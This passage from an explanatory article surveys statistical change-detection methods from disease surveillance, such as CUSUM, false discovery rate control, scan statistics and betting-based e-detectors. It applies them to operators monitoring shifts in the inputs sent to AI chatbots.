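Fricker, Hegler and Dunfee (2008), in *Comparing syndromic surveillance detection methods*, explain where the formula comes from. Each day's increment is the logarithm of the ratio of the count's probability after the change to its probability before. For two normal distributions with the same standard deviation and means δ standard deviations apart, that logarithm is δ(*z* − δ/2). Dividing by δ gives *z* − *k*, where *k* = δ/2.

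The table compares the daily test with a CUSUM that has almost the same average run length. The CUSUM figures use *k* = 0.5, *h* = 4.77 and standard approximations.

| Lasting rise, in standard deviations | Average days to alert, daily test | Average days to alert, CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 741 | about 740 |
| 0.5 | 161 | 35 |
| 1 | 44 | 10 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 3.9 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.5 |

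The daily test is slightly faster for large jumps, and the CUSUM is far faster for small ones.

The CUSUM is also far more sensitive to mistakes in the baseline. If the expected count is half a standard deviation too low, every day looks like a small rise, and a false alarm comes about every 35 days instead of every two years. Weekly cycles and trends cause similar trouble, so Fricker and colleagues first predict each day's count by regression and then apply the CUSUM to the prediction errors. (Some authors call the EARS statistics C1, C2 and C3 CUSUMs too, but C1 and C2 are daily tests with a moving baseline.)

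### Testing monitors with simulated outbreaks

Researchers cannot compare detection methods well using real outbreaks, because there are too few of them and their starting dates are too uncertain. They therefore add simulated cases to a series of counts, run each method on the result, and record whether and when it raises an alert.

Fricker and colleagues tested the methods on background counts that were also simulated. They set every method's threshold so that false signals came 100 days apart on average. In one scenario, with a large seasonal cycle and outbreaks that peaked at a quarter of the average count, C1 and C2 caught about 25% to 35% of outbreaks. A CUSUM with a 56-day baseline caught nearly 80% of those lasting 15 days, the longest tested. When C1 and C2 did catch an outbreak, they could be a day or two quicker. Some of the CUSUM's advantage came from its longer baseline, since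 a CUSUM with a seven-day baseline did worse.

Jackson, Baer and colleagues (2007), in *A simulation study comparing aberration detection algorithms for syndromic surveillance*, used real counts from nine Seattle-area emergency departments. To make 310 outbreaks, they took the shapes of five historical epidemics, including the 1979 anthrax release at Sverdlovsk, and scaled them to last 1 to 32 days and total 5 to 50 cases. They added each outbreak to the counts for four syndromes, with a separate series for each start date on every second day of 2004, which gave 226,920 series to test. Each method's threshold gave one alert per 100 days on the original data.

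C1 detected 34% of the outbreaks, C2 39% and C3 36%. The best method, a regression on three years of data with terms for weekday, month, holidays and trend, detected 54%. It did much better on rarer syndromes, detecting 85% of outbreaks in a syndrome with two visits a day but 28% in one with 60. When a syndrome that averaged 35 visits a day received 20 extra in a single day, the regression detected the increase less than half the time.

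These figures slightly overstate how well the methods work, because the study counts any alert during an outbreak as a detection, even an unrelated one. With one alert per 100 days, a 32-day outbreak has about a 28% chance of coinciding with at least one unrelated alert. Jackson and colleagues also point out that the methods reliably found only large, sudden surges, which a clinician or someone looking at a chart would probably notice anyway.

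Jackson and colleagues tested two moving averages that combine several days' evidence, though not a true CUSUM. The one that gave today's count a weight of 0.9, which made it close to a daily test, detected 45% of outbreaks, and the one with a weight of 0.4 detected 41%. Accumulating evidence evidently doesn't help much when most outbreaks end within about a week and the method ignores weekly cycles. It should help more with AI inputs, to the extent that new uses of a chatbot persist after people discover them.

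A stricter threshold also reduces detection far more for some methods than for others. Watkins, Eagleson and colleagues (2009), in *Disease surveillance using a hidden Markov model*, simulated hepatitis A outbreaks in Western Australia, where the real data had only 31 cases in 150 days. A hidden Markov model assumes each area is in one of two unobserved states, normal or outbreak, and estimates the probability of each from the recent counts. The table shows the share of 64 small outbreaks, averaging eight cases each, that three of the methods detected.

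| Method | False alarms on about 5% of days | False alarms on about 1% of days |
|---|---|---|
| C2 | 85.9% | 10.9% |
| CUSUM, 14-day baseline | 96.9% | 75.0% |
| Hidden Markov model, 14-day baseline | 100% | 93.8% |

An operator who chose C2 based on the first column, then raised the threshold to reduce false alarms, would have had a nearly useless monitor. The hidden Markov model's drawback was slower detection, which took an average of 5.0 days at the looser setting, compared with 3.9 for the CUSUM. The model also had the advantage of using cases in neighbouring postcodes, which the other two methods ignored.

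Detection methods can only be compared fairly at equal false alarm rates. Many users of EARS believed that its C3 method was more sensitive than C2. In *Initial Evaluation of the Early Aberration Reporting System*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues found that this was true only because C3 also raised more false alarms at the usual settings. They also found that false alarms increase when each day's count resembles the previous day's. At a 4% false alarm rate, introducing a moderate correlation between successive days reduced a simple daily test's chance of detecting a slowly building outbreak on its first day from about 20% to 7.5%.

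An AI operator can run a more complete test than any of these by inserting messages instead of numbers. For example, it could add 50 invented requests for fake reviews to a copy of last month's traffic and run the whole monitor on that copy, which would test the labeller and the list of concepts as well as the threshold. But real misuse may not resemble what the testers thought of, which is also a weakness of tests that use invented epidemics.

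### Two thousand concepts at once

The earlier figure of three false alarms a day across 3,000 US counties assumed one series per county, but each system might track ten or more, such as separate symptoms or hospitals, according to Issues in Science and Technology. Ten series per county, each with the same 0.1% false alarm rate, would produce 30 false alarms a day.

An AI monitor can track thousands of concepts. Suppose an operator tracks 2,000 whose daily counts are independent and normally distributed, and raises an alert whenever a count is more than three standard deviations above its mean. If the operator knows each mean and standard deviation exactly, the chance of a false alarm is 0.135% per concept per day, or 2.7 false alarms a day in total. If the operator estimates both from the previous seven days, as C1 does, the chance rises to about 1.5%, or about 31 false alarms a day.

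Suppose also that one real shift occurs each month and always raises one alert.

| | False alarms in 30 days | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|
| Known mean and standard deviation | 81 | 1.2% |
| Both estimated from seven days | about 930 | 0.1% |

Even in the better case, checking every alert is worthwhile only if the harm prevented by acting early on a real shift outweighs the effort of more than 82 checks. Health departments have had trouble with frequent alarms while monitoring far fewer series. *Optimizing Biosurveillance Systems that Use Threshold-based Event Detection Methods* (Fricker and Banschbach, 2009) quotes the researcher Shmueli, who wrote that most people monitoring such systems had learned to ignore the alarms because there was one nearly every day.

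In real data, counts of rare concepts don't follow a normal distribution. If a concept appears in one message every two days on average, and the messages arrive independently, its daily count exceeds the mean by three standard deviations whenever three or more arrive on the same day. That happens on about 1.4% of days, ten times the rate for a normal distribution, even with a perfect baseline.

Concepts also overlap, since one message may involve legal advice, a landlord and anger. Overlap doesn't change the average number of false alarms, but it makes them arrive in clumps. The operator might have a quiet week and then get 20 alerts in a day, all caused by the same messages, and could easily mistake them for 20 independent signs of drift.

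### Stricter thresholds

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable chance of a false alarm by the number of tests. If the operator will accept a 5% chance of any false alarm on a given day, each of the 2,000 concepts gets a 0.0025% chance. This raises the threshold from 3 to 4.06 standard deviations and reduces false alarms from 81 a month to about 1.5.

With the new, higher threshold, the monitor misses 85% of one-day jumps of three standard deviations, up from 50% with the old one. If one such jump occurs each month, the positive predictive value rises from 0.6% to about 9%.

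The correction also raises the threshold sharply when the baseline is short. If the mean and standard deviation come from only seven days, the same guarantee requires a threshold of about 11 estimated standard deviations. An operator monitoring 2,000 concepts therefore needs a longer baseline than a health department monitoring ten syndromes.

Strict thresholds delay the detection of lasting changes much less if the monitor accumulates evidence. Suppose the operator wants one false alarm a month across all 2,000 concepts, so each concept needs an average run length of 60,000 days. A daily test would need a threshold of 4.15 and would take more than three years on average to detect a lasting rise of one standard deviation. A CUSUM would need *h* of about 9.1, and its average delay would rise only from 10 days to 19. With one real shift a month, about half of the CUSUM's alerts would be real,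 assuming every shift lasts long enough to be detected.

This calculation is correct only if the baselines are accurate. If the expected counts for 200 of the concepts were half a standard deviation too low, those 200 would together raise about two false alarms a day.

A less strict alternative to Bonferroni is to control the false discovery rate, the expected proportion of alerts that are false, counting days without alerts as zero. Burkom, Murphy and colleagues, in *Public Health Monitoring Tools for Multiple Data Streams*, describe the procedure. For each concept, the operator computes a *p*-value, the probability of a count at least this high if nothing has changed. It sorts the *N* values from smallest to largest and finds the largest *j* for which the *j*th value is below

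*j*α / *N*,

where α is the target rate. Every concept up to the *j*th then gets an alert.

With 2,000 concepts and a target of 5%, a concept that moves alone must exceed the Bonferroni threshold of 4.06. If 20 concepts move together, each must exceed only 3.29. The method helps with broad changes, such as a new product feature that affects many concepts, but barely helps with a new scam that affects one. It assumes that the counts are independent or tend to rise together. Shares of traffic can violate this assumption, because when one share rises, others must fall. The version that allows for any dependence divides the limit by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*N*, which is about 8.2 for 2,000 concepts.

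Even with a 5% false discovery rate, fewer than 95% of alerts may be real. On a day when nothing has changed, any alert is false, and the procedure allows alerts on 5% of such days. A month with one real shift would therefore have about 1.5 days with false alerts and at most one day with a real alert.

Controlling the proportion over a monitor's whole life would avoid this, but the threshold then has to rise over time. A late change may therefore take very long to detect, according to *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026), a review of methods for monitoring many series. *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* (2025) proposes a different measure, error over patience, which relates the errors to how long the monitor has been running. A limit on false alarms per month is probably easier for an overseer to use, because it can match the number of alerts that staff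 have time to check.

### Unequal thresholds

With a fixed budget of false alarms, an operator can do better by not giving every concept the same threshold. Fricker and Banschbach worked this out for a hypothetical system covering all 3,141 US counties, with a budget of four false signals per period. A common threshold of 3.018 gave a 15.4% chance of detecting an attack that raised one county's count by two standard deviations. They then assumed that a county's chance of attack was proportional to its population, and found the thresholds that maximised the overall chance of detection. For a county with probability *p* of being the target, and an attack that raises the count by γ standard deviations, the best threshold is

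*c* − ln(*p*)/γ,

where *c* is a constant that keeps the total within the budget. The threshold was 0.91 for Los Angeles County and 6.92 for Loving County, Texas, which had 60 residents. The overall chance of detection rose to 33.3% with no more false signals.

For AI inputs, the operator can replace *p* with a weight that combines how likely a shift is with how much harm it would do. Suppose 50 of the 2,000 concepts are a hundred times as important as the rest, and the operator wants to detect rises of two standard deviations. If the budget stays at 2.7 false alarms a day, the thresholds become about 1.6 for the important concepts and 3.9 for the others. The chance of detecting such a rise on a given day goes from 16% to 65% for the important concepts and to 3% for the others.

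This is a large gain for no extra checking, but it depends on choosing the right 50 concepts. A new kind of misuse that affects only concepts on the other list would be harder to detect than before. The improvement in predictive value is also small, because nearly all of the 2.7 false alarms a day would now be about serious subjects, where it would be most harmful for staff to start ignoring alarms.

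### Grouping related concepts

The operator can also run fewer tests by adding related concepts together. They could group the 2,000 concepts under 20 broad headings, test only the headings each day, and look at the concepts under a heading when it raises an alert. At a threshold of 3, there would be less than one false alarm a month.

Monitoring the total for a heading instead of each concept makes widespread changes easier to detect and isolated changes harder to detect. Suppose a heading covers 100 independent concepts, each with a standard deviation of 10. The standard deviation of their total is 10 × √100, or 100. If every concept rises by 3, none looks unusual, but the total rises by 300, or three standard deviations. If a single concept rises by 50, it is five standard deviations above its own mean, but the total rises by only half a standard deviation. Issues in Science and Technology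 describes the same problem for cities that pool their hospitals' data, where cases spread across the city become easier to detect but a cluster at one hospital is hidden in the total.

An operator can test both levels, since 20 headings add only 1% to the number of tests. It can also combine *p*-values within a heading instead of adding the counts, which stops common concepts from drowning out rare ones. Burkom and colleagues describe Fisher's method, which computes

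−2 × (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ).

If the *n* tests are independent and nothing has changed, Fisher's statistic, which is −2 times the sum of the natural logs of the *p*-values, follows a chi-squared distribution with 2*n* degrees of freedom. Ten *p*-values of 0.06 give about 56, and a value at least that large would occur by chance only about three times in 100,000. Checking only the smallest *p*-value would find nothing, because none of the ten is below 0.05.

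The assumption of independence matters a great deal here. If all ten concepts describe the same messages in different ways, the ten values are closer to one piece of evidence counted ten times. Burkom and colleagues simulated a similar method that adds *p*-values instead of multiplying them. It detected outbreaks well when the series were independent, but its performance fell sharply when they were correlated and the alert rate was held constant. Fisher's method had the same problem to a lesser degree.

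### The scan statistic

Grouping requires the operator to choose the groups before knowing where a change will occur. The scan statistic avoids this by testing a huge number of overlapping groups and correcting for having tested them all. *A Space–Time Permutation Scan Statistic for Disease Outbreak Detection* (Kulldorff, Heffernan and colleagues, 2005) presents a version developed for New York City's emergency-room data.

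The program considers circles of up to 5 kilometres in radius around 446 points, and for each circle the most recent one to seven days. It works out how many cases to expect in each combination of circle and period from the case counts alone. If a postcode usually has 2% of the city's cases, the program expects 2% of today's. With *c* cases in the circle, μ expected, and *C* cases in the whole data set, the score is

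(*c*/μ)^*c* × ((*C* − *c*)/(*C* − μ))^(*C* − *c*).

The program keeps only the highest-scoring combination among those with more cases than expected. To judge whether that score is unusual, it repeats the search 999 times, each time shuffling the dates among the cases and keeping the highest score. If the real score ranks *R*th among all 1,000 scores, the *p*-value is *R*/1,000. Each shuffled search has as many chances as the real one to find a cluster by luck, so the *p*-value already accounts for the number of combinations.

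A *p*-value of 0.0027 is about 1/365, so a daily analysis with that threshold should produce about one false signal a year. Kulldorff and colleagues used this threshold in a test on a year of past diarrhoea visits. They found two signals when they searched by the patient's home postcode and six when they searched by hospital. The strongest signal by home postcode came on 9 February 2002, with 63 cases over two days in an area where 34.7 were expected. A citywide rise, probably due to rotavirus, began the next day.

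They also tried a cruder method that used each postcode's count from seven days earlier as today's expected count. It found a "significant" outbreak on all 365 days because it treated a noisy estimate as exact. The same error increases false alarms from 2.7 to 31 a day in the 2,000-concept example.

An operator could adapt the scan statistic by searching a hierarchy of concepts instead of a map. The program would score every concept and heading over the last one to seven days, keep the highest score, and compare it with the highest scores from shuffled data. Shuffling the dates of whole messages would keep the concepts in each message together, so the comparison would allow for overlap between them. The operator would get one *p*-value a day instead of 2,000, along with the name of the concept or heading responsible.

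The guarantee of one false signal a year holds only if the shuffled data vary as ordinary traffic does. Shuffling treats all dates as interchangeable, so weekly cycles that differ between concepts produce false signals. Kulldorff and colleagues dealt with a similar problem by shuffling dates only within the same day of the week. News stories, exam seasons and single users who send hundreds of messages also make real traffic more uneven than shuffled traffic, and would be harder to handle. Gaps in the data can produce false signals too, as in the first trial in New York, where several highly significant signals were due to hospitals with missing records.

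The rate also applies to each analysis separately. New York ran two analyses for each of three syndromes, so at that threshold it should have expected six false signals a year. An operator who ran a separate scan for each of 50 countries would again get nearly one false signal a week.

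## Monitors that learn which concepts to watch

A fixed list of concepts can't reveal a change that affects nothing on the list. Song (2026) proves a general version of this in *Nonparametric Change-Point Detection for Modern Data*. If a summary of the inputs has the same distribution before and after a change, a test that uses only the summary will detect the change no more often than it raises false alarms. In one of Song's simulations, 200 measurements all rose by the same amount, and a detector that monitored their total detected the change in 443 of 500 runs. When half rose and half fell by that amount, it detected the change in 34 runs.

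Another option is to look at the data first and then watch whichever concept has moved most, though a few of 2,000 concepts will stand out by chance every day. The stricter thresholds described earlier correct for this by counting the tests. This correction doesn't work when a language model reads the inputs and suggests concepts, because nobody can count the concepts it might have suggested.

*Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem with a monitor that keeps revising its hypothesis about what has changed, but tests each hypothesis only on inputs that arrive afterwards. This is the same principle as checking a language model's suggestions on fresh samples, except that here every new input is a fresh sample. The method uses the mathematics of gambling to control false alarms.

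### Evidence as winnings

Suppose a gambler starts with one unit of money and bets repeatedly that a stream of data has changed. The odds are set to be fair if nothing has changed. In that case, no strategy can make money on average, and the chance of ever multiplying the stake by *c* is at most 1/*c*. Turning one unit into 100 would have at most a 1% chance, so it is strong evidence that the data has changed.

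*Retrain or not retrain* (Vovk, Petej and colleagues, 2021) uses this idea to decide when a prediction model needs retraining. Its method, a conformal test martingale, gives each new observation a score and ranks it among all the scores so far. If nothing has changed, every rank is equally likely, so the method bets that the ranks will be unusually high or low. The paper tests this on a stream of wine measurements that switches from white wines to red. When the score was a wine's distance from the nearest training example, the winnings typically passed 100 units after 29 red wines.

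The method has two weaknesses for long-running monitors. The money shrinks while the inputs stay the same, so when a change comes late, the bets must first win back the losses. The red wines also join the ranking, so after enough of them, red wine looks normal.

Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, deal with the first weakness by starting a new bet, with one unit of money, at every observation. An e-detector is a non-negative running score that satisfies a bound when nothing has changed. Whenever someone stops the monitor, the score's expected value is at most the expected number of observations so far. The total money in all the bets is an e-detector. If the monitor raises an alert when this total reaches 1/α, the average run length is at least 1/α.

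Setting fair odds requires knowing what to expect when nothing has changed. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (2024) avoids estimating this by sending the same prompts to two models and betting on differences between their answers. An operator monitoring inputs has only one stream, so Zhou and colleagues estimate the baseline from a calibration set, a sample of *m* inputs from before any change.

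### The rules of the game

Before input *t* arrives, the betting program chooses a witness function, *f*ₜ. This function gives every possible input a score, which should be high for inputs typical of the period after the change and low for the rest. When the input *X*ₜ arrives, the return on the bet is its score minus the average score in the calibration set:

*r*ₜ = *f*ₜ(*X*ₜ) − [*f*ₜ(*Z*₁) + … + *f*ₜ(*Z*ₘ)] / *m*.

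The monitor then updates its total wealth, *M*ₜ, starting from *M*₀ = 0:

*M*ₜ = (1 + *M*ₜ₋₁)(1 + λₜ*r*ₜ).

The 1 in the first bracket is the fresh unit of money. The factor λₜ sets the size of the bet, and Zhou and colleagues keep it at 0.5 so that no single bet can lose all the money. The monitor raises an alert when *M*ₜ reaches 1/α.

For example, suppose the program is checking for a rise in requests for customer reviews. Its witness function gives 0.9 to a request for a review and 0.1 to any other input. Three of the 30 calibration inputs are review requests, so the average score over all 30 is (3 × 0.9 + 27 × 0.1)/30, or 0.18. The next four inputs alternate between review requests and other requests.

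| Input | Score | Return | Multiplier | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earbud review | 0.9 | 0.72 | 1.36 | (1 + 0) × 1.36 = 1.36 |
| Visa question | 0.1 | −0.08 | 0.96 | (1 + 1.36) × 0.96 = 2.27 |
| Earbud review | 0.9 | 0.72 | 1.36 | (1 + 2.27) × 1.36 = 4.44 |
| Python bug | 0.1 | −0.08 | 0.96 | (1 + 4.44) × 0.96 = 5.22 |

If every other input continued to be a review, the wealth would pass 300 on the 27th input. If reviews stayed at their old rate of one in ten, the average return would be 0.1 × 0.72 − 0.9 × 0.08 = 0. The wealth would then grow on average only by the one unit added at each step, so its expected value after *t* inputs would be *t*. Since the wealth must reach 1/α to raise an alert, a false alarm takes at least 1/α inputs on average.

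### Why the bet comes first

The program may use any method to choose the witness function, including asking a language model, but it must choose before *X*ₜ arrives. If it could choose afterwards, it could bet on a property that no calibration input shares, because almost every input has one. It would bet on "mentions a birthday" when someone asks for a birthday poem, then on "mentions a visa" when the next person asks about a visa. Each return would be close to 1 and each multiplier close to 1.5, so the wealth would pass 300 after 12 inputs, whatever they were about.

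The program must not have access to the calibration set either. A concept with a true share of 10% is absent from 4% of random samples of 30. A program that could search the calibration set would find a concept that was missing by chance and bet on it. The concept would keep appearing in the stream at its usual 10%, so the wealth would grow steadily even without drift.

With these two rules, there is no need to count tests. The number of concepts the program considered and rejected doesn't matter, because each bet returns zero on average, or close to it, until the inputs change.

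### How a language model proposes concepts

Zhou and colleagues tried several ways to choose the witness function. One trains a classifier on embeddings, and another trains a classifier on 32 features from a sparse autoencoder. The method most relevant to overseers has four steps and uses yes-or-no concepts suggested by a language model, GPT-4.1 mini.

1. The model reads each past input separately and lists key phrases that describe it. The instructions can tell it what kinds of change matter, such as the content of clinical notes but not their writing style.
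2. Clustering software groups the phrases into 25 topics. A statistical search then looks for the moment when the topics' shares changed most, and identifies which topics moved.
3. The model sees the topics that moved, with their phrases and example inputs, and proposes concepts as questions. In one run on restaurant reviews, the topic "atmosphere" had risen by 18 percentage points and a topic about prices by 15.
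4. The model answers each proposed question for each past input. A second search, now on the answers, estimates when the change happened and picks at most four concepts.

Zhou and colleagues use clusters because a long stream of inputs won't fit into a single prompt, and a model may miss information in the middle of a long prompt.

The search in the fourth step weighs the size of a change against the number of concepts needed to describe it. After *t* inputs, it tries every plausible starting point τ and every set of up to four concepts, and looks for the highest value of

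(τ − 1)(*t* − τ + 1)/*t* × *D*² − *k*,

where *k* is the number of concepts in the set and *D*² adds up the squared changes in their averages, after rescaling. Suppose 41 inputs have arrived and the candidate starting point is the 21st. The first factor is then 20 × 21/41, or 10.2. A concept whose average moved by half a standard deviation adds 2.6 to the score and costs 1, so it stays. A concept that moved by 0.3 standard deviations adds only 0.9, so the search drops it.

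Finally, the program fits a logistic regression, a simple classifier, that uses the answers to the chosen questions to distinguish inputs before the estimated change from inputs after it. The probability it gives for "after" is the witness function for the next bet. A wrong guess about the change wastes some bets, but the average return stays near zero if nothing has changed.

The output is easy to read because the bets consist of questions. An overseer who receives an alert also sees which concepts the program was betting on and how their shares had moved. Zhou and colleagues point out that those concepts may only be correlated with the real cause.

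### Tests on reviews, birds and clinical notes

Zhou and colleagues built streams from three collections of real data. In the first, the opening 50 restaurant reviews came from a pool in which 52% mentioned ambiance, and the next 300 came from a pool in which 88% did. The second used photographs of seabirds in the same way. Yellow bills became more common in some streams and white crowns in others.

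The third collection came from the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), where an AI scribe drafts clinical notes and doctors edit them. On 25 February 2026 the vendor updated the scribe's model and disclosed little about what had changed. The researchers took rheumatology notes from the 60 days on either side of the update and recorded how each draft differed from the doctor's final version. Because this collection consists of AI outputs and doctors' edits rather than the scribe's inputs, it tests the detection method but doesn't show that input drift can reveal a problem.

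The researchers compared the learning monitors with fixed monitors, which used conformal ranks and a score chosen in advance. Some fixed monitors measured distance from typical past data. Others measured movement in one direction in embedding space, a direction the researchers set by writing a description of the expected change. An ensemble averaged the wealth of the concept monitor and the embedding monitor. The table shows which learning monitors had the shortest average detection delays at the same nominal average run length.

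| Stream | Change | Shortest delays |
|---|---|---|
| Restaurant reviews | Ambiance, 52% to 88% | Concepts, then ensemble |
| Seabirds | Yellow bills, 17% to 64% | Ensemble, then concepts |
| Seabirds | White crowns, 30% to 95% | Ensemble, then concepts |
| Clinical notes | Model update | Ensemble and embeddings |

On the reviews, the concept monitor was only slightly slower to detect the change than an "oracle" given the true direction of the change in advance. It quickly arrived at questions such as "Does the review mention the ambiance or atmosphere of the restaurant?" A fixed monitor whose direction came from a written description of ambiance was slow, so knowing the right concept doesn't help much if it is translated poorly into an embedding. For white crowns, the concept monitor sometimes found the opposite concept, a dark head or crown, which works equally well for detection.

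The clinical update made drafts shorter and better organised, and doctors had less to delete. The embedding monitor detected this broad change sooner than the concept monitor, which asks only a handful of questions, but the concept monitor still outperformed monitors with fixed questions. Across 18 streams, 46 of the concept monitor's 72 final concepts were about unneeded content, and the average share of notes matching them fell from 79% to 60%. Another 21 were about correcting clinical facts, and their average share rose slightly, from 56% to 61%. The hospital's AI operations team found the concept monitor more actionable than the embedding monitor, and rheumatologists' impressions of the update agreed with the concept monitor's findings on unneeded content.

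The comparison with fixed monitors probably somewhat overstates the gain from learning. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026), in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales*, prove that conformal detectors of the kind Zhou and colleagues used as fixed monitors can be far slower than necessary. They describe better detectors, which also learn their scores and control the average run length exactly for independent data. But in the restaurant test, the oracle was the fastest monitor even though it used the same conformal method as the other fixed monitors, so most of their delay must have come from watching the wrong direction.

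The concept monitor's false alarm rate is also less certain than its speed, because the researchers did not measure it. To save money, they ran only the other monitors on streams with no change, where the false alarm rates were acceptable. They argue that this result carries over because the concept monitor differs only in its choice of features, which is a sound argument if the code follows the rules. The 30 or more clinical streams for each monitor also amount to a single case, because they all came from one update in one department, with only 190 notes after the change.

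Monitoring a typical stream of up to 350 restaurant reviews cost $2.26, or at least 0.6 cents per review, and monitoring a clinical stream of up to 250 notes cost $13.59. The cost per input is more than ten times that of running Clio on a conversation, partly because the model has to answer each new question for all past inputs. An operator with a million messages a day would want to run such a monitor on a sample.

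### What the theorem assumes

Zhou and colleagues prove that the average run length is at least 1/α in the limit, as the calibration set grows without bound. Apart from technical conditions, the theorem assumes that

- the inputs are independent and, until a change, all come from the same distribution;
- the calibration set is a random sample from that distribution, independent of the stream;
- the program chooses each witness function using only earlier inputs from the stream.

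A monitor with a long average run length can still raise many early false alarms. For example, one that raised a false alarm on its first day half the time, and otherwise ran for two months, would average about a month. *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control* (Ramdas, 2026) proves that with an exact e-detector, the chance of a false alarm within the first *t* inputs is at most *t* divided by the threshold, which rules out this behavior. The theorem for calibration sets covers only the average run length. But in simulations with a threshold of 300 and 30 calibration inputs, Zhou and colleagues found that false alarms came at about the same times as with an exact e-detector.

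The operator can satisfy the third assumption by writing the software correctly. Real traffic breaks the first, and often the second.

### Linked inputs and changing days

Inputs to a chatbot aren't independent. *A Year in LLM Serving* (Nixon, Durbin and colleagues, 2026) examined 6.12 billion requests made to a commercial platform over a year and found that most models received the majority of their requests from relatively few users. In *ServeGen* (2025), multi-turn conversations accounted for almost 10% of the traffic to one reasoning model. In the example above, one person who sent 15 review requests in a row would push the wealth from zero past 300, even if nobody else's behaviour changed.

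The guarantee can fail completely when scores depend on one another. Han and Qu (2026), in *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, used a conformal betting monitor on the errors of forecasting software, with a threshold that should have limited false alarms to about 5% of runs. The monitor raised an alert in at most 1 of 60 runs on artificial data with independent scores, but in all 135 runs on unaltered real data. The real data may have contained some genuine drift, but the monitor also raised alerts in all 60 runs when the researchers fed the complete forecasting system artificial data with no drift. Replacing the detector with e-detectors didn't help.

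Chatbot inputs should depend on one another less than these forecasting errors do, because successive forecasts shared 95 of their 96 target values. An operator can reduce the dependence further by taking one message from each account and shuffling the messages within each day. Han and Qu recommend running the complete monitor on data known to contain no drift before trusting its guarantee, which is sensible for any operator.

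Shuffling within days can't remove differences between days. Suppose the calibration set comes from weekdays, when about 35% of a chatbot's conversations are personal, and the share rises to 49% on Saturday. If the program bets on "is a personal conversation" with a simple score of 1 or 0, its wealth will typically grow by about 4% per input and pass 300 within 150 inputs. The resulting alert would be a false alarm, since an overseer wouldn't care about this change. A separate calibration set for weekends would fix this case, but it wouldn't help with shifts caused by news stories, which can't be predicted.

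*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem with a betting monitor that adapts to mild input drift and raises an alert only if predictions get worse in a way the monitor can't adjust for. In the paper's example, a tool predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, in a patient population that gets younger. Sepsis is easier to predict in younger patients, so no alert is necessary. But the method needs the correct answer for each input after the prediction, and a chatbot's operator, unlike a hospital, usually doesn't get it.

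Like any other baseline, the calibration set must be free of misuse. In a new deployment, it may be hard to find even 30 inputs that an overseer would accept as normal.

### When the labeller changes during the game

A new labeller can cause false drift here too, and Zhou and colleagues warn that it would break their guarantee. The operator therefore has to relabel the calibration set after each labeller update, so that the same version labels both the calibration set and the stream.

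A second betting process can monitor the labeller. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) proposes this for systems in which one language model grades another's answers. The operator sets aside some human-labelled items, and the current grader scores one of them at regular intervals. The items never change, so only a change in the grader can alter the results. When Li replaced one version of Gemini with another, the method detected the change in all 60 runs and never attributed it to the product. A common alternative, which repeats an ordinary significance test after every new result, raised false alarms on 75% of streams with no change.

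The same design would work for concept labels, but the check on the labeller has to be fast. Otherwise, the main monitor will raise its alert first and point to the wrong cause. Li's method therefore waits for a set number of further items after an alert before attributing it to the product. When a stricter grading prompt also distorted the main monitor, the method identified the correct cause in 110 of 120 runs with a wait of 300 items.

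### Calibration sets for rare concepts

In simulations by Zhou and colleagues, 30 calibration inputs were enough to keep the average run length (the average number of inputs before a false alarm) above targets of up to 10,000. But a chatbot with a million inputs a day receives 10,000 in under 15 minutes, so its operator would need a target of 30 million to average one false alarm a month.

At such a threshold, small errors in the calibration average become serious, especially for rare concepts. Suppose one input in 1,000 asks about toxins, and the program bets on that concept with a score of 1 or 0. A calibration set of 30 will contain no such input 97% of the time. The estimated average is then zero, so the program loses nothing on other inputs and multiplies its wealth by 1.5 whenever someone asks about toxins. If it kept betting on this concept, its wealth would pass 30 million after about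 23,000 inputs, causing a false alarm about every half hour instead of every month.

A larger calibration set solves this. For a concept this rare, the operator would need about 250,000 calibration inputs to make it unlikely that the wealth tends to grow when there is no drift. An established service would have that many old messages if it has kept them. Labelling them would cost about $125 for each new concept, at Clio's price per conversation.

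It is harder to get the program to propose a rare concept at all. The clustering step works with changes in 25 topics. A type of misuse that rises from one input in 10,000 to one in 1,000 would provide about one set of key phrases per thousand inputs, which would probably be absorbed into a larger topic. The smallest change in the experiments with a known answer was 36 percentage points. Learned concepts are therefore most useful for detecting common changes that nobody expected, and a fixed list is still better for rare changes that can be anticipated.

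### Combining learned and fixed concepts

An operator can run both kinds of monitor under one guarantee, because the average of several e-detectors is also an e-detector. Shin and colleagues note that this follows because the expected value of an average is the average of the expected values, however closely related the detectors are. Overlapping concepts, which were a problem for Fisher's method of combining *p*-values, therefore can't invalidate the average.

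Averaging delays detection only modestly, because a detector's wealth grows exponentially after a change. Suppose the operator averages 2,000 detectors, each betting on one concept, and only the one for customer reviews has detected a change. The average reaches 300 by the time that detector's wealth reaches 600,000. If every second input were a review, this would happen on the 85th input instead of the 27th.

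The operator can also give the detectors unequal weights, as long as it sets them in advance. Suppose it gives half of the weight to a learning monitor and splits the rest evenly among the detectors for a fixed list of 50 serious concepts. Each concept's detector then has a weight of 1% and can raise an alert by itself once its wealth reaches 30,000, while the learning monitor can do so at 600.

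## What disease surveillance missed and falsely reported

New York City's health department compared the alerts from its emergency-room system with outbreaks it learned of in other ways, which provides a detailed record of how this kind of monitoring works in daily use.

### The first year in New York

From November 2001 to November 2002, 39 emergency departments, which handled about three quarters of the city's emergency visits, sent the health department records of 2.5 million visits. Every day the health department tested the counts for four syndromes, both citywide and for clusters around particular hospitals or home postcodes. It set the threshold for each test so that chance alone would produce about one alert every 100 days.

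| Syndrome | Citywide alerts | Alerts during seasonal waves |
|---|---|---|
| Respiratory | 22 | 14 |
| Fever | 22 | 21 |
| Diarrhoea | 18 | 15 |
| Vomiting | 24 | 21 |

Influenza caused the waves in the first two syndromes, and norovirus and rotavirus, two common stomach viruses, caused those in the others. Only 15 of the 86 citywide alerts came outside these waves. Four tests would produce about that many alerts by chance in a year, but eight of the 15 were respiratory alerts that coincided with more asthma visits or a steady rise in respiratory complaints.

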